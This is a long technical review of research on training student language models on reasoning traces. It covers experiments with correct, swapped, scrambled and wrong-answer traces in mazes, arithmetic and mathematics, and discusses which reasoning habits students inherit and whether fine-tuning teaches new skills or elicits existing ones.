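Prose reasoning is hard to check, so nobody knows exactly how many steps in the QwQ traces were valid. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which a program can check everything. The model gets a 30 × 30 grid with walls, a start and a goal, and must output a legal path from start to goal, though not necessarily the shortest one.

The training traces are records of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells it could visit next. For each cell, it adds the distance travelled so far to an estimate of the distance left, then continues from the cell with the lowest total. The trace records each time the algorithm adds a cell to the list and each time it finishes with a cell. A program checks a trace by replaying these steps. It rejects the trace if, for example, a step enters a wall or finishes with a cell that was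 never on the list, or if the steps lead to a different path from the one in the answer.

Valmeekam and colleagues trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. They trained one model only on mazes and their correct paths, and a second on the correct A* trace for each maze as well. For a third, they randomly swapped the traces between mazes, so each maze kept its correct path but came with a flawless trace from a different maze. Unlike training on wrong answers, this keeps every answer correct and makes only the trace useless.

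The students trained on two types of maze. Wilson's algorithm makes mazes without loops, while the Searchformer method scatters walls at random and allows loops. The table shows the percentage of test mazes each student solved.

| Test mazes | Wilson, no trace | Wilson, correct | Wilson, swapped | Cave, correct | Cave, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson (no loops) | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 | 40.8 | 45.8 |
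| Kruskal (no loops) | 6.9 | 83.2 | 85.0 | 44.6 | 51.0 |
| Depth-first (no loops) | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 | 19.9 | 29.0 |
| Drunkard's Walk (loops) | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 | 62.1 | 95.4 |
| Searchformer (loops) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 56.2 | 89.1 |

On Wilson mazes, search traces swapped in from other mazes were as useful as correct ones, and both were far better than no trace. For students trained on caves, swapped traces were much better than correct ones. These results held with a second set of starting weights and with a different random swap.

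Students trained on correct traces can do worse than students trained on swapped traces, and one likely reason is that correct traces are hard to write. The student has to keep an accurate record of a search over thousands of tokens. Across the test sets, the first error was a malformed line in 31% to 36% of responses from students trained on correct traces, compared with 4% to 10% for students trained on swapped traces. Students trained on correct traces also often reached the 32,000-token limit without giving a path. A student trained on swapped traces can write any plausible search before working on the maze itself.

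That doesn't explain why an irrelevant trace beats no trace by 73 points. A new model might learn from the traces how grids and neighbouring cells work, or the extra tokens might give it more computation before it commits to a path. Puduppully and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which meaningless filler tokens improved results on some tasks, but did not replace reasoning in which each step depends on the last.

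The 73-point advantage also disappeared when the student was a pretrained model. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the searches written out in English. It solved 99.7% of new Wilson mazes after training without traces, 100% after correct traces and 98.0% after swapped ones. On depth-first mazes, which it had not trained on, the scores were 78.2%, 99.3% and 76.6%. They describe these results as largely consistent with the earlier ones, since the model trained on swapped traces improved enormously on the 1.3% it scored before fine-tuning. But training without traces produced nearly all of that improvement. On depth-first mazes, only correct traces raised the score further, and on Drunkard's Walk mazes the model scored 23 points lower after training on swapped traces than after training without traces.

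Another experiment swapped only some of the traces in a smaller Wilson set. With a quarter, half and three quarters of the traces swapped, students solved 64.7%, 61.8% and 60.0% of new mazes. When all were swapped, accuracy rose again to at least the level reached with correct traces. Valmeekam and colleagues take this to mean that consistency matters more than correctness in traces. Havrilla and Iyer saw a similar pattern when they deleted lines from addition traces. The student reached 60% accuracy when each line had a 75% chance of being deleted, and 91% when every line was deleted. Plausibly, a student can learn to use the intermediate steps or to do without them, but has trouble when it can't tell which the next example will require.

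### Swapped and scrambled arithmetic

Puduppully and colleagues repeated the swap with the synthetic word problems from the first section. In a typical problem, the model must calculate the total number of organs from the number of manatees in a salt marsh and the number of organs in each manatee. All numbers wrap around to 0 after 22, so every answer is between 0 and 22. The student models had 124 million parameters and were trained from scratch on problems that need up to 15 operations.

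They also scrambled the beginnings of traces. For the "10%" version, they shuffled all the tokens in the first tenth of a trace's sentences, rounded up to whole sentences, and left the rest intact. This affected about 21% of the tokens. Scores are the percentage of correct answers, regardless of what the trace looked like.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
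| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| First 50% scrambled | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| Wholly scrambled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| No trace | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

About 15% of the problems have the answer 0, because any product that includes a zero is 0. A student that always answers 0 would therefore score about 15%, and the swapped-trace student scored hardly better on problems longer than those in its training data.

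The student that wrote about a different problem scored 81.7% on familiar problems, but almost half of these need four operations or fewer, and it solved nearly all of those. Its accuracy was 66% at eight operations and 30% at eleven. The student without any trace did at least as well at every length. Both seem to have done as much of each problem as they could without written working, and writing about a different problem seems only to have hindered the first student.

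Scrambling had a different effect. With the first 30% of sentences scrambled, the student got 75% of the 15-operation problems right, three times as many as without a trace. Its traces open with a jumble and then continue in proper sentences that use values no readable sentence has defined. In one, the first legible step sets a quantity equal to B, which is 13, though B has appeared only in the jumble. The student evidently still does the calculation, but the first few quantities are also the easiest to work out without writing anything down, because they often come straight from the problem. The harmless 10% version therefore shows that a student can do without the opening of a trace, but not that it could do without a tenth taken from the end.

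### Right answers with invalid traces

Students trained on swapped or scrambled traces never wrote a valid trace in either setting. This is expected for the swapped traces, which taught students to write about a different problem. Students reproduce the kind of trace they are shown, and in another arithmetic experiment they also reproduced steps the problem didn't need.

Further training with reinforcement learning made the maze students better at the task but did not reliably make their traces valid. Valmeekam and colleagues used a method called GRPO, which scored only the path. The student trained on swapped Wilson traces went from 83.3% to 99.5% on Wilson mazes, and all its traces were still invalid. The student trained on correct cave traces went from 56.2% to 89.1% on caves, but the share of its right answers that came with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%. For the student trained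 on correct Wilson traces, validity rose slightly, from 97% to 98%.

Correct training traces don't guarantee valid working either. On the hardest arithmetic problems, the student trained only on valid traces gave 750 right answers with invalid traces, the 31.6% mentioned in the first section. In 352 of these cases, the checker couldn't parse the trace. In 377, a step used the wrong quantity. Of these 377, the substitution didn't change the value in 234, and a later multiplication by zero removed the error in 119. The puzzles have only 23 possible values and many zeros, so wrong steps often still lead to the right answer, and the 31.6% partly reflects this. In problems with larger numbers, this would happen less often.

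The same decline appears in mazes, though, which involve no multiplication by zero. Valmeekam and colleagues trained a student on correct searches of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On new mazes in that range, 88% of its right answers came with a valid trace. On mazes whose correct search takes 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, the student solved only 16%, and 52% of those right answers came with a valid trace. In both settings, a right answer is weaker evidence of valid working the further a problem lies beyond the training range.

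### Why the two settings disagree

Swapped traces helped students on some unfamiliar mazes but not on harder arithmetic. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that this is because the new mazes have a different layout on a grid of the same size, while the harder word problems need a longer chain of calculations, each of which depends on the one before. A model can do only a certain amount of work internally for each token. Beyond that it has to write down intermediate results, and an irrelevant trace has no room for them.

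The form of the answer may matter too. A path through a maze is long, and the student can track its position from the moves it writes, so it can keep working while it writes the answer. The answer to a word problem is a single number, so a student that hasn't calculated it by the end of the trace has no more space to do so. Neither paper tests this explanation. One could test it by taking students trained on swapped maze traces and giving them mazes that require increasingly long searches, since the published test of longer searches used only a student trained on correct traces.

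Kambhampati, who worked on both studies, uses the maze results to make a broad argument in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2026). The paper, written with Valmeekam and colleagues, argues that the text before an answer can help a model without logically leading to that answer, and that calling it "reasoning" gives people false confidence in it. The maze and arithmetic experiments show that useful text can be invalid, but not that validity has no value for training. The later arithmetic paper concludes that the meaning of traces matters for generalisation, and the pretrained maze student needed correct traces to do well on depth-first mazes.

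The "structure" that students are supposed to learn includes at least two properties: whether the steps of a trace follow from one another, and whether the trace concerns the problem at hand. These experiments damage the two separately. Shuffling a trace disconnects its steps but keeps it on the right problem, while swapping replaces it with a coherent trace about the wrong problem. The next table compares students' scores after each kind of damage with the score of a student trained on answers or worked solutions alone, which is a fairer baseline for judging a trace's value than the untrained model.

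| Damage | Steps connect? | About the problem? | Damaged traces | No traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps shuffled, competition problems | No | Yes | 56.1 | 49.5 |
| All foreign steps, competition problems | No | No | 44.5 | 49.5 |
| Traces swapped, arithmetic from scratch | Yes | No | 81.7 | 87.6 |
| Traces swapped, Wilson mazes, pretrained model | Yes | No | 98.0 | 99.7 |
| Traces swapped, Wilson mazes from scratch | Yes | No | 83.3 | 10.0 |

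In four of the five rows, traces related to the problem helped and unrelated traces did some harm. The exception is the small maze model, which was trained from scratch. I would put more weight on the other four rows when fine-tuning a pretrained model, though some of their differences are small and the tasks vary widely.

In the useful traces, much of each step can be worked out from the problem and the text so far. This is true of most steps in a near-miss wrong-answer trace, and of traces with scattered wrong digits, because the true values can still be inferred. Shuffled steps and foreign steps often fail this condition. Being about the right problem is not enough, since ordered traces beat shuffled ones by ten points on the competition problems. Chandra and colleagues' nonsense solutions caused harm, so looking like a solution is not enough either.

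This explanation fits the results on pretrained models, but these experiments weren't designed to test it. A direct test would swap whole thoughts blocks between problems in the competition traces that Li and colleagues used, leave each solution in place, and compare a student trained on the altered traces with one trained on the solutions alone. If the swapped blocks helped a pretrained student, the explanation would be wrong.

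## Which reasoning habits does the student take over?

A pretrained student needs traces whose steps follow from one another, but this leaves open which reasoning habits it picks up from them. Gandhi and colleagues came to that question because they were puzzled by how differently two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, responded to identical reinforcement learning. Both were poor at Countdown before training, but afterward Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

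The reward was 1 for a right answer plus 0.1 for the right format, so it didn't favour any particular way of reasoning. Even so, about 30 steps into the 250-step training, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate. It also began to check its results and abandon failing approaches more often. Llama rarely did either at any point in training.

### Four habits in Countdown

The four habits that the researchers tracked could look like this when the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target is 32:

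| Habit | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Verification | "30 + 25 − 3 = 52, which is more than 32." |
| Backtracking | "Adding the big numbers overshoots, so I'll subtract them." |
| Subgoal setting | "First I'll try to make 8 from 30, 25 and 3." |
| Backward chaining | "32 is 8 × 4, so I need an 8." |

Gandhi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to count the habits in the responses. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four more often than both Llama and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning strengthens what appears in successful attempts, so it can't strengthen backtracking in a model that never backtracks. The researchers therefore suspected that a shortage of these habits was holding Llama back.

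They tested the idea by fine-tuning Llama on Claude's traces for 1,000 puzzles and then repeating the reinforcement learning. With traces that showed the habits, Llama matched or overtook Qwen. In two control sets, the traces contained no reasoning and were either empty or filled with as many placeholder tokens as a real trace has. After fine-tuning on either set, Llama finished at about 30% to 35%, roughly the same as without fine-tuning, so extra length alone doesn't explain the improvement. Qwen even did worse after fine-tuning on empty traces, because it stopped trying out the habits.

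Llama did equally well when every trace in the preparatory set had the four habits but a wrong answer. This seems to conflict with Chandra and colleagues' Countdown results, where students of wrong-answer traces scored about half as much as students of right-answer traces. The difference is probably due to the reinforcement learning that followed imitation in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment. Chandra and colleagues tested their students straight after imitation, before any errors they had copied could be corrected. Gandhi and colleagues' students went on to make thousands of their own attempts and were rewarded only for the right ones. They needed to learn a way of searching from the traces, but the reward could correct their arithmetic. The two experiments used different models and teachers, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that wrong answers matter much less in preparation for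 reinforcement learning than in a model's final training.

When Llama had learned all four habits, reinforcement learning made it verify and backtrack more, and set subgoals and work backwards less. But when the preparatory traces combined backtracking with only either subgoal setting or working backwards, Llama kept that second habit, so neither was useless. Perhaps trial and error was enough for Countdown, where a player can tell at once whether a sum hits the target. Gandhi and colleagues expect other tasks to favour other habits.

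Llama could also pick up the habits from text that had nothing to do with the game. The researchers had a larger Qwen model rewrite mathematical web pages as questions, thoughts and answers. They made two sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one from pages that showed the habits and a control set from pages that mostly didn't. After further training on the first set and then reinforcement learning on Countdown, Llama did about as well as Qwen. With the control set, it improved only a little. The rewriting model may have added some of the habits itself, because the instructions for the first set explicitly asked for them, but Llama still carried them over from general mathematics to a number game.

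### Better results outside mathematics

Tian and colleagues tested transfer to tasks further from the training data, and their results look even more favourable to wrong-answer traces. Their teacher, Qwen3-8B, generated traces for competition mathematics. They discarded any trace longer than 8,192 tokens, took equal numbers of right-answer and wrong-answer traces, and trained separate students on the two sets for 20 passes. The table gives average percentage scores on four mathematics tests, three collections of general questions (MMLU, MMLU-Pro and BBH) and two tests of planning and medicine. In each cell, the score after right-answer traces comes first.

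| Student | Mathematics | General questions | Planning and medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.6 / 37.2 | 41.5 / 52.4 | 45.0 / 48.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5 / 53.5 | 51.4 / 66.2 | 51.0 / 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.2 / 63.8 | 65.9 / 75.8 | 63.9 / 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0 / 74.1 | 71.3 / 81.2 | 66.6 / 68.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 19.7 / 20.5 | 36.7 / 51.1 | 39.5 / 49.2 |

In mathematics, neither kind of trace consistently leads to higher scores. On the other tests, students trained on wrong-answer traces score higher in every comparison, and the gap is widest on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.7% on it after training on wrong-answer traces and 32.7% after training on right-answer ones. The gap on MMLU-Pro is at least 13 points for all five students, far too large to be due to chance.

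Tian and colleagues attribute this to variety. They argue that right answers tend to come from a few standard solution patterns, which a student can memorise. Wrong-answer traces err in many different ways, and fitting them all pushes the student towards reasoning that holds up in new settings. The training loss did fall more gradually on the wrong-answer traces, as this account predicts, but harder or messier text would have the same effect.

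Their other evidence is the entropy of the students' writing. Entropy measures how undecided a model is about its next token. If p(v) is the probability it gives to token v, the entropy is

H = − Σᵥ p(v) ln p(v)

Suppose two students have just written "So x = 3." and can continue in only two ways:

> Student A: "Therefore" 95%, "Wait" 5%. Entropy 0.20.
> Student B: "Therefore" 50%, "Wait" 50%. Entropy 0.69.

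The student trained on wrong answers is much more likely to reconsider its reasoning than the student trained on right answers. Its average entropy was 1.01 when reasoning about mathematics, compared with 0.75 for the other student, and 0.92 compared with 0.67 in other subjects. It also wrote words like "maybe", "wait" and "but" more often, and used fewer digits.

Tian and colleagues interpret the high entropy as wider exploration. In one of their examples, the student trained on right answers solves an equation, gets x = 0 and submits it, although the problem rules out zero. The other student first gets 3, rejects it, and then reaches the correct answer, 5. But high entropy isn't good in itself, because a student that had learned to write random digits would also be very uncertain about its next token.

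The student may also copy the hesitant wording directly from the training text. *Know When to Stop* (2026) compares right and wrong traces of similar length from a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model and finds more unproductive self-reflection in the wrong ones. Across all the models tested, the wording pattern that best predicted failure was more than four times as common in wrong traces as in right ones. A student that imitates wrong-answer traces would hesitate more even if hesitating did not improve its accuracy.

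### Were the wrong answers wrong?

The mathematics result has a more basic problem. Tian and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assign an error type to each wrong-answer trace, and it labeled 2,599 of the 3,660 mathematics traces (71%) "Evaluation System".

The classification scheme comes from *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), for which people with postgraduate degrees annotated long traces section by section. Its eight categories cover errors such as misreadings, faulty logic and bad arithmetic. Tian and colleagues added another category, "Evaluation System", which their instructions to Gemini define as either an incorrect reference answer or a correct answer that the checking program failed to read. By Gemini's classification, then, most of these traces had the right answer and counted as wrong only because they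 failed an automatic check.

Gemini may have judged too many traces correct. It had to pick a single label, and when a solution to a hard problem looked plausible, it could have mistakenly concluded that the reference was wrong. But even if it misjudged a third of those 2,599 traces, nearly half of the "wrong" set would still be correct.

A second experiment gives some idea of how much this matters. Tian and colleagues also trained students on traces for MMLU questions, where Gemini gave the "Evaluation System" label to only 23% of the wrong-answer traces. The unfamiliar tests for these students were mathematics, planning and medicine. Training on wrong answers put them ahead by an average of 2.0 points in mathematics and 1.4 points in planning and medicine, though the two largest students gained essentially nothing. With the mathematics traces, the average lead had been 12.0 points on general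 questions and 4.1 on planning and medicine.

The advantage is thus large where most of the answers marked wrong were probably right, and it nearly vanishes where most were probably wrong. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the direction of transfer also differs: one case goes from mathematics to general knowledge and the other goes the opposite way. But it does make the headline result poor evidence that students benefit from errors.

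Something in the mathematics set must still explain a 21-point gap on MMLU-Pro, possibly the form of its answers. Untrained Llama3.1-8B scored 0.5% on that exam, far below chance, so the scores must depend heavily on whether a program can find the model's answer. The right-answer set contains only endings that the checker could read and match. Part of the other set failed because the checker couldn't read the ending, so that set probably states answers in more varied ways. A student trained for 20 passes on only one kind of ending might keep using it on multiple-choice questions.

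The result from the mixed set fits this explanation. Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.7% on MMLU-Pro after training on right-answer and wrong-answer traces together, the same as after training on wrong-answer traces alone. Right-answer traces evidently do no damage when wrong-answer traces are also included. A good test would split the wrong-answer traces by Gemini's label, then train one student on the apparently correct ones and another on an equal number of real failures.

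Tian and colleagues went on to propose a way of training on the mixture, called GLOW. It multiplies the loss of each trace by a weight

w = α (1 − σ(βΔ))

where Δ is how much the student's loss on that trace fell since the previous pass, α and β are constants, and σ squeezes its input to between 0 and 1. Traces that the student is slow to learn count for more. Early in training, up to about 80% of the most heavily weighted traces had wrong answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, the method raised the average on general questions from 65.6% to 67.3%, compared with ordinary training on the same mixture.

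### When a check does some work

A student that writes "wait" more often may have copied the phrase without learning to check its work. It is checking only if the result can change what it writes next.

Counting words can understate or overstate a reasoning habit. Late in its reinforcement learning, Gandhi and colleagues' Qwen model stopped writing remarks like "8*35 is 280 which is too high" but kept the habit, trying one combination after another until one reached the target. Students trained on shuffled traces opened with "Wait" before there was anything to reconsider. Removing such keywords from the training traces did little harm.

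In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models rarely change their answers when they reflect. They collected 3,427 responses from each of eight models on five mathematics tests. They had another model mark every place where a response arrived at a possible answer, and treated everything after the first such place as reflection. More than 90% of reflections ended with the same answer or another correct version of it. Reflections that turned a wrong answer into a right one usually made up less than 2%. Reflection took up 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

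He et al. report that human judges found about 68% of the reflections in their collection of reasoning traces useless and 27% of the sections redundant. The traces came from QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the kinds of models that developers use as teachers. The researchers favoured traces that probably contained errors, so these models' ordinary output may be less wasteful.

One trace in Tian and colleagues' training data shows how a check can fail. The problem gives a graph of the distance Sam has driven and asks for the average speed over five hours. The labels on the vertical axis go up by 40 miles every two units, so each unit stands for 20 miles. The teacher reads each unit as 40 miles and gets a total of 320 miles instead of 160. It checks the total by multiplying 8 by 40 again, then by adding up the hourly distances, which it had calculated with the same wrong scale.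 Both checks agree with the total, and the teacher confidently answers 64 miles per hour instead of 32. A student that imitates this trace practises the wording of a careful check without going back to the axis labels, the only place where the mistake could have been found.

Kang and colleagues also tested what students gain from reflection. They took right-answer traces that reached the correct answer more than six times and made six training sets by cutting the traces off after the first time, the second time, and so on up to the sixth. The teacher then wrote a final response for each shortened trace. Each set had 28 million tokens, so the set with the most reflection covered 3,405 problems, while the set with the least covered 6,754.

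The students with the most reflection in their training scored about 4.1 points higher than those with the least, despite having seen half as many problems. Of that gain, 3.8 points came from getting the first answer right more often, and 0.3 came from revisions after the first answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that repeated reflection shows the student several routes to the same answer, which helps it find a route of its own. These traces were unlikely to teach correction, since in all of them the first answer was already right and the teacher only confirmed it.

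This measure leaves out checks that happen before the first answer. If a model corrects a bad subtraction halfway through, Kang and colleagues count that as part of reaching the first answer. Some of the improvement in first answers could therefore come from better checking along the way.

That may help reconcile these results with Countdown, where verification was among the habits that reinforcement learning strengthened. A Countdown player compares each attempt with a known target, so checking often shows that an attempt is wrong. Competition mathematics provides no such target, so the model has to judge its own argument, often by going through it again with the same misreading.

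Checking less does not necessarily improve reasoning either. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) examines a method in which a model learns from the token-by-token judgements of a copy of itself that has extra information about the problem. With that information, the copy has less reason to hesitate. In the trained models, words like "check" and "verify" fell from 1.63 to 1.35 per 1,000 tokens, and accuracy on problems that need long reasoning also fell. The paper does not establish whether the reduced checking was the main cause of the lower accuracy.

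### Unneeded steps

Students also take over unwanted habits. The clearest demonstration comes from Puduppully and colleagues' synthetic word problems. The standard training traces for these problems calculate only the quantities that a solution needs. In one experiment, the researchers replaced them with traces that calculate every quantity in the problem, so all the steps were valid but many were irrelevant to the question.

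On problems with 15 operations, a student trained on the standard traces left out every unneeded step 99.9% of the time. A student trained on the padded traces did so only 40.2% of the time, mostly because 37.8% of the problems had no unneeded steps to leave out. When a problem did have unneeded steps, this student almost always included at least one.

When only 10% of the traces were free of padding, the share of lean solutions rose to 73.9%. Excluding problems with nothing to omit, the student still wrote a lean solution more than half the time. One possible reason is that it always wrote its most probable next token. The padded traces calculate quantities in random order, which spreads the probability over many possible next steps, while the lean traces all make the needed steps more probable.

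The student's solutions were lean partly because it had copied a habit of calculating to the end of the chain, not because it chose only the relevant steps. In the standard problems, the question always concerns the last quantity in the chain of calculations. Puduppully and colleagues kept the text of each problem but asked about an earlier quantity, so a lean solution would stop sooner. On problems with 20 operations, the share of correct answers that included unneeded steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and with more irrelevant sentences in the text it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Nearly all the extra steps led towards the quantity in the original question. The student still stopped where it should most of the time.

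Those students were tiny, but *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* reports a similar inheritance in large pretrained ones. It compares DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss as teachers. Both solved the same set of about 500,000 problems, and every training trace had a right answer. DeepSeek-R1's traces branch often, starting a new idea before following the last one very far, while gpt-oss's traces tend to pursue one line of deduction. Students trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces often got stuck in redundant branches too. The table gives each student's average percentage score on five mathematics tests.

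| Student | DeepSeek-R1 traces | gpt-oss traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5 | 76.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 29.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4 | 62.7 |

Longer training did not close the gap, and neither did letting the students write up to 96,000 tokens instead of 32,000. But the two teachers differ in many ways, so the table alone can't show that branching caused it. Experiments within one teacher's traces provide better evidence. Removing the DeepSeek traces with the most frequent branching raised the students' scores by 3.6 points on average, even though they had less data to train on. Deleting random steps from the gpt-oss traces badly hurt the students, but deleting them from DeepSeek's did little harm and sometimes helped. Many of DeepSeek's steps were apparently unnecessary, unlike those in the QwQ traces of the earlier deletion experiment.

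### What a dead end does to the rest of a trace

Inherited branching matters more because models often can't abandon a bad idea without it affecting their later reasoning, as Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) found in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* They had ten reasoning models answer each of several hundred mathematics and science questions 16 times, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet draw every trace as a graph of steps. From the graph they calculated the share of steps that belonged to abandoned attempts. For all ten models, answers to the same question were more often right when this share was lower. The share predicted correctness more consistently than the length of the trace or the amount of reviewing in it.

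A correlation like this could just mean that a model flounders when it doesn't know how to solve a problem. So Feng and colleagues took 240 traces with wrong answers and cut each off right after a failed branch. They had the model continue from there eight times, with the branch left in, removed, or replaced by a short summary. The table shows the percentage of continuations that reached the right answer.

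| Model | Failed branch | Left in | Taken out | Summarised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | First | 20.9 | 29.4 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Last | 9.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | First | 28.1 | 36.4 | 29.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Last | 16.5 | 27.3 | 25.2 |

Removing the failed branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. In three of the four rows, replacing it with a summary gave most of the same gain, so the harm seems to come mainly from the text of the failed attempt, which keeps influencing the model after it moves on. The size of the effect is less certain, because all these traces ended up wrong and cutting any long passage might have helped a little. None of the edits removed a sound passage for comparison.

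Feng and colleagues edited traces at test time and trained no students on them, so we can only infer how their result applies to students that inherit branching. A student that learns to start more branches would have more failed ones in its own traces, which would lower its chances of answering correctly. This is not a reason to remove every dead end from training data, since students trained on bare worked solutions did poorly. The problem with DeepSeek's traces was that they branched often and gained little from it.

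*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) separates verbose overthinking, where a model reaches the right answer and keeps it through further reasoning it doesn't need, from harmful overthinking, where it reaches the right answer but abandons it as it continues to reason. Reducing verbose overthinking did not reduce harmful overthinking. Training a student on shorter traces could therefore save a lot of tokens without making it less likely to abandon a right answer.

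### Other inherited behaviour

Habits also pass between models that act as software agents. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with SWE-agent-LM-32B, a student trained on Claude's records of fixing bugs. The student took over all the teacher's actions but varied them less, with an entropy 0.41 bits lower. Imitation can therefore also narrow a model's behaviour, in contrast to the more hesitant students trained on wrong-answer mathematics traces. The paper suggests that copying the teacher's procedure may help the student succeed, but the evidence is weak, since successful attempts shared 20.4% of the teacher's patterns of tool use and failed ones shared 19.3%.

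The evidence on guessing and overconfidence is mostly about teachers. He et al. asked models to find the errors in long traces. OpenAI's o1-preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking often treated flawed traces as correct, and DeepSeek-R1 did 36% worse on its own traces than on those of other reasoning models. Fine-tuning would train a student to reproduce a teacher's unjustified "that checks out" like any other text, so the student could reasonably be expected to pick up some of the overconfidence. Measuring this would require comparing students of more and less overconfident teachers, which the experiment didn't do.

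He and colleagues found a different fault in student models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. When asked to critique a finished solution, the models tended to solve the problem themselves instead. Their training had consisted largely of problems followed by solutions, and they apparently kept to that pattern here too.

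## Does the student learn something new, or start using what it already had?

Llama-3.2-3B rarely checked its work on Countdown until Gandhi and colleagues trained it on traces that included checking. The traces may have taught it a new procedure. Or the model may have already learned to check and backtrack from its pretraining text, and the traces only got it to use those skills. Researchers call this second possibility elicitation.

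The two explanations differ on how much errors in the traces should matter. If traces teach the procedure, the student learns something wrong from each false step, and too many of them should keep it from learning the procedure. If traces mainly change the form of the student's output, so that it uses skills it already learned in earlier training, errors should do little harm.

### Ten worked solutions

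Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor’s New Reasoning*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, on only ten worked solutions. The solutions came from a version of the same model that Alibaba had trained to follow instructions, and the student trained on each one 20 times. Other students trained on ten wrong or damaged solutions. Scores are percentages, and the average covers five mathematics tests.

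| Ten training examples | MATH-500 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.2 | 37.8 |
| Right answers | 81.2 | 64.0 |
| Wrong answers | 79.2 | 62.6 |
| Steps shuffled | 69.8 | 52.4 |
| Garbled characters | 64.4 | 51.6 |
| Reasoning and answer mismatched | 48.4 | 46.7 |
| Answers without working | 16.8 | 8.3 |

Ten examples can't contain much of the mathematics in five tests, so the model must have had most of the skill already. Wrong answers in the training examples reduced its 26-point gain by only 1.5 points. Training on answers alone taught it to skip the working, and it lost most of what it could do before.

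Even with ten examples, the content of the steps and the way they connect matter. The shuffled, garbled and mismatched examples are also laid out in steps, but they led to scores 12 to 17 points lower than right answers did. Yang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the gain comes mostly from imitating the format of a step-by-step solution.

The student also stopped improving when the researchers gave it more data, up to 2,500 examples. They take this as a sign that imitating a format soon stops helping. Another reason could be that the student already scored nearly as high as its teacher. After ten examples, it averaged 57.3% on six tests, and the teacher averaged 61.0%.

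Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller model from the same series, gained just as much from the same ten solutions, rising from 24.1% to 46.9% on the six tests. Most other models gained far less. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 3.6% to 11.2%, and DeepSeek-Math-7B from 9.9% to 10.2%. The DeepSeek model's scores on four of the six tests did not change, which suggests that such light training hardly affected its output. The model can be trained to do better, since its makers' instruction-tuned version scores 37.8%. Ten examples were enough mainly for models that were ready to write this kind of solution.

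### Rewards that carry no information

Reinforcement learning normally rewards right answers, but in *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used a simulated coin toss to decide whether to reward each answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% on MATH-500, still gained 21.4 percentage points. It gained 24.1 points when only answers that matched a wrong solution were rewarded, and 29.1 points when right answers were rewarded.

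Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so whatever improved must already have been in the model. Part of it was a habit of writing out its working as Python code, which it could not run. Before training, it did this in 65% of its responses, and those were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. After training with random rewards, more than 95% of responses contained code. Shao and colleagues could get much of the gain without training by forcing every response to open with a sentence announcing a Python solution, which raised the score by 15 points. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points, since that model had no useful coding habit to bring out.

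Coin tosses reward and penalise every habit equally often, so it is less obvious how they could strengthen one habit over another. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule in the training method that limits how far a single round of updates can move a token's probability. If the limit is a 20% increase, a token with a probability of 5% hits it at 6%, while a token at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching it. Rewards given by chance can therefore do more to strengthen what the model already tends to write. When the researchers switched clipping off, some runs improved and others got worse, apparently by chance.

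Random rewards mostly failed to help Llama and OLMo2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, and sometimes made them worse. Some later work suggests that memorised test questions may explain the difference. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports that when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B can reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that false rewards make the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. That would still be elicitation, but of answers rather than skill. It would fit the results on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data. On that test, the weak and false rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The ten-example study used the same model and also tested it on MATH-500,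 so memorised answers may have inflated its gains too.

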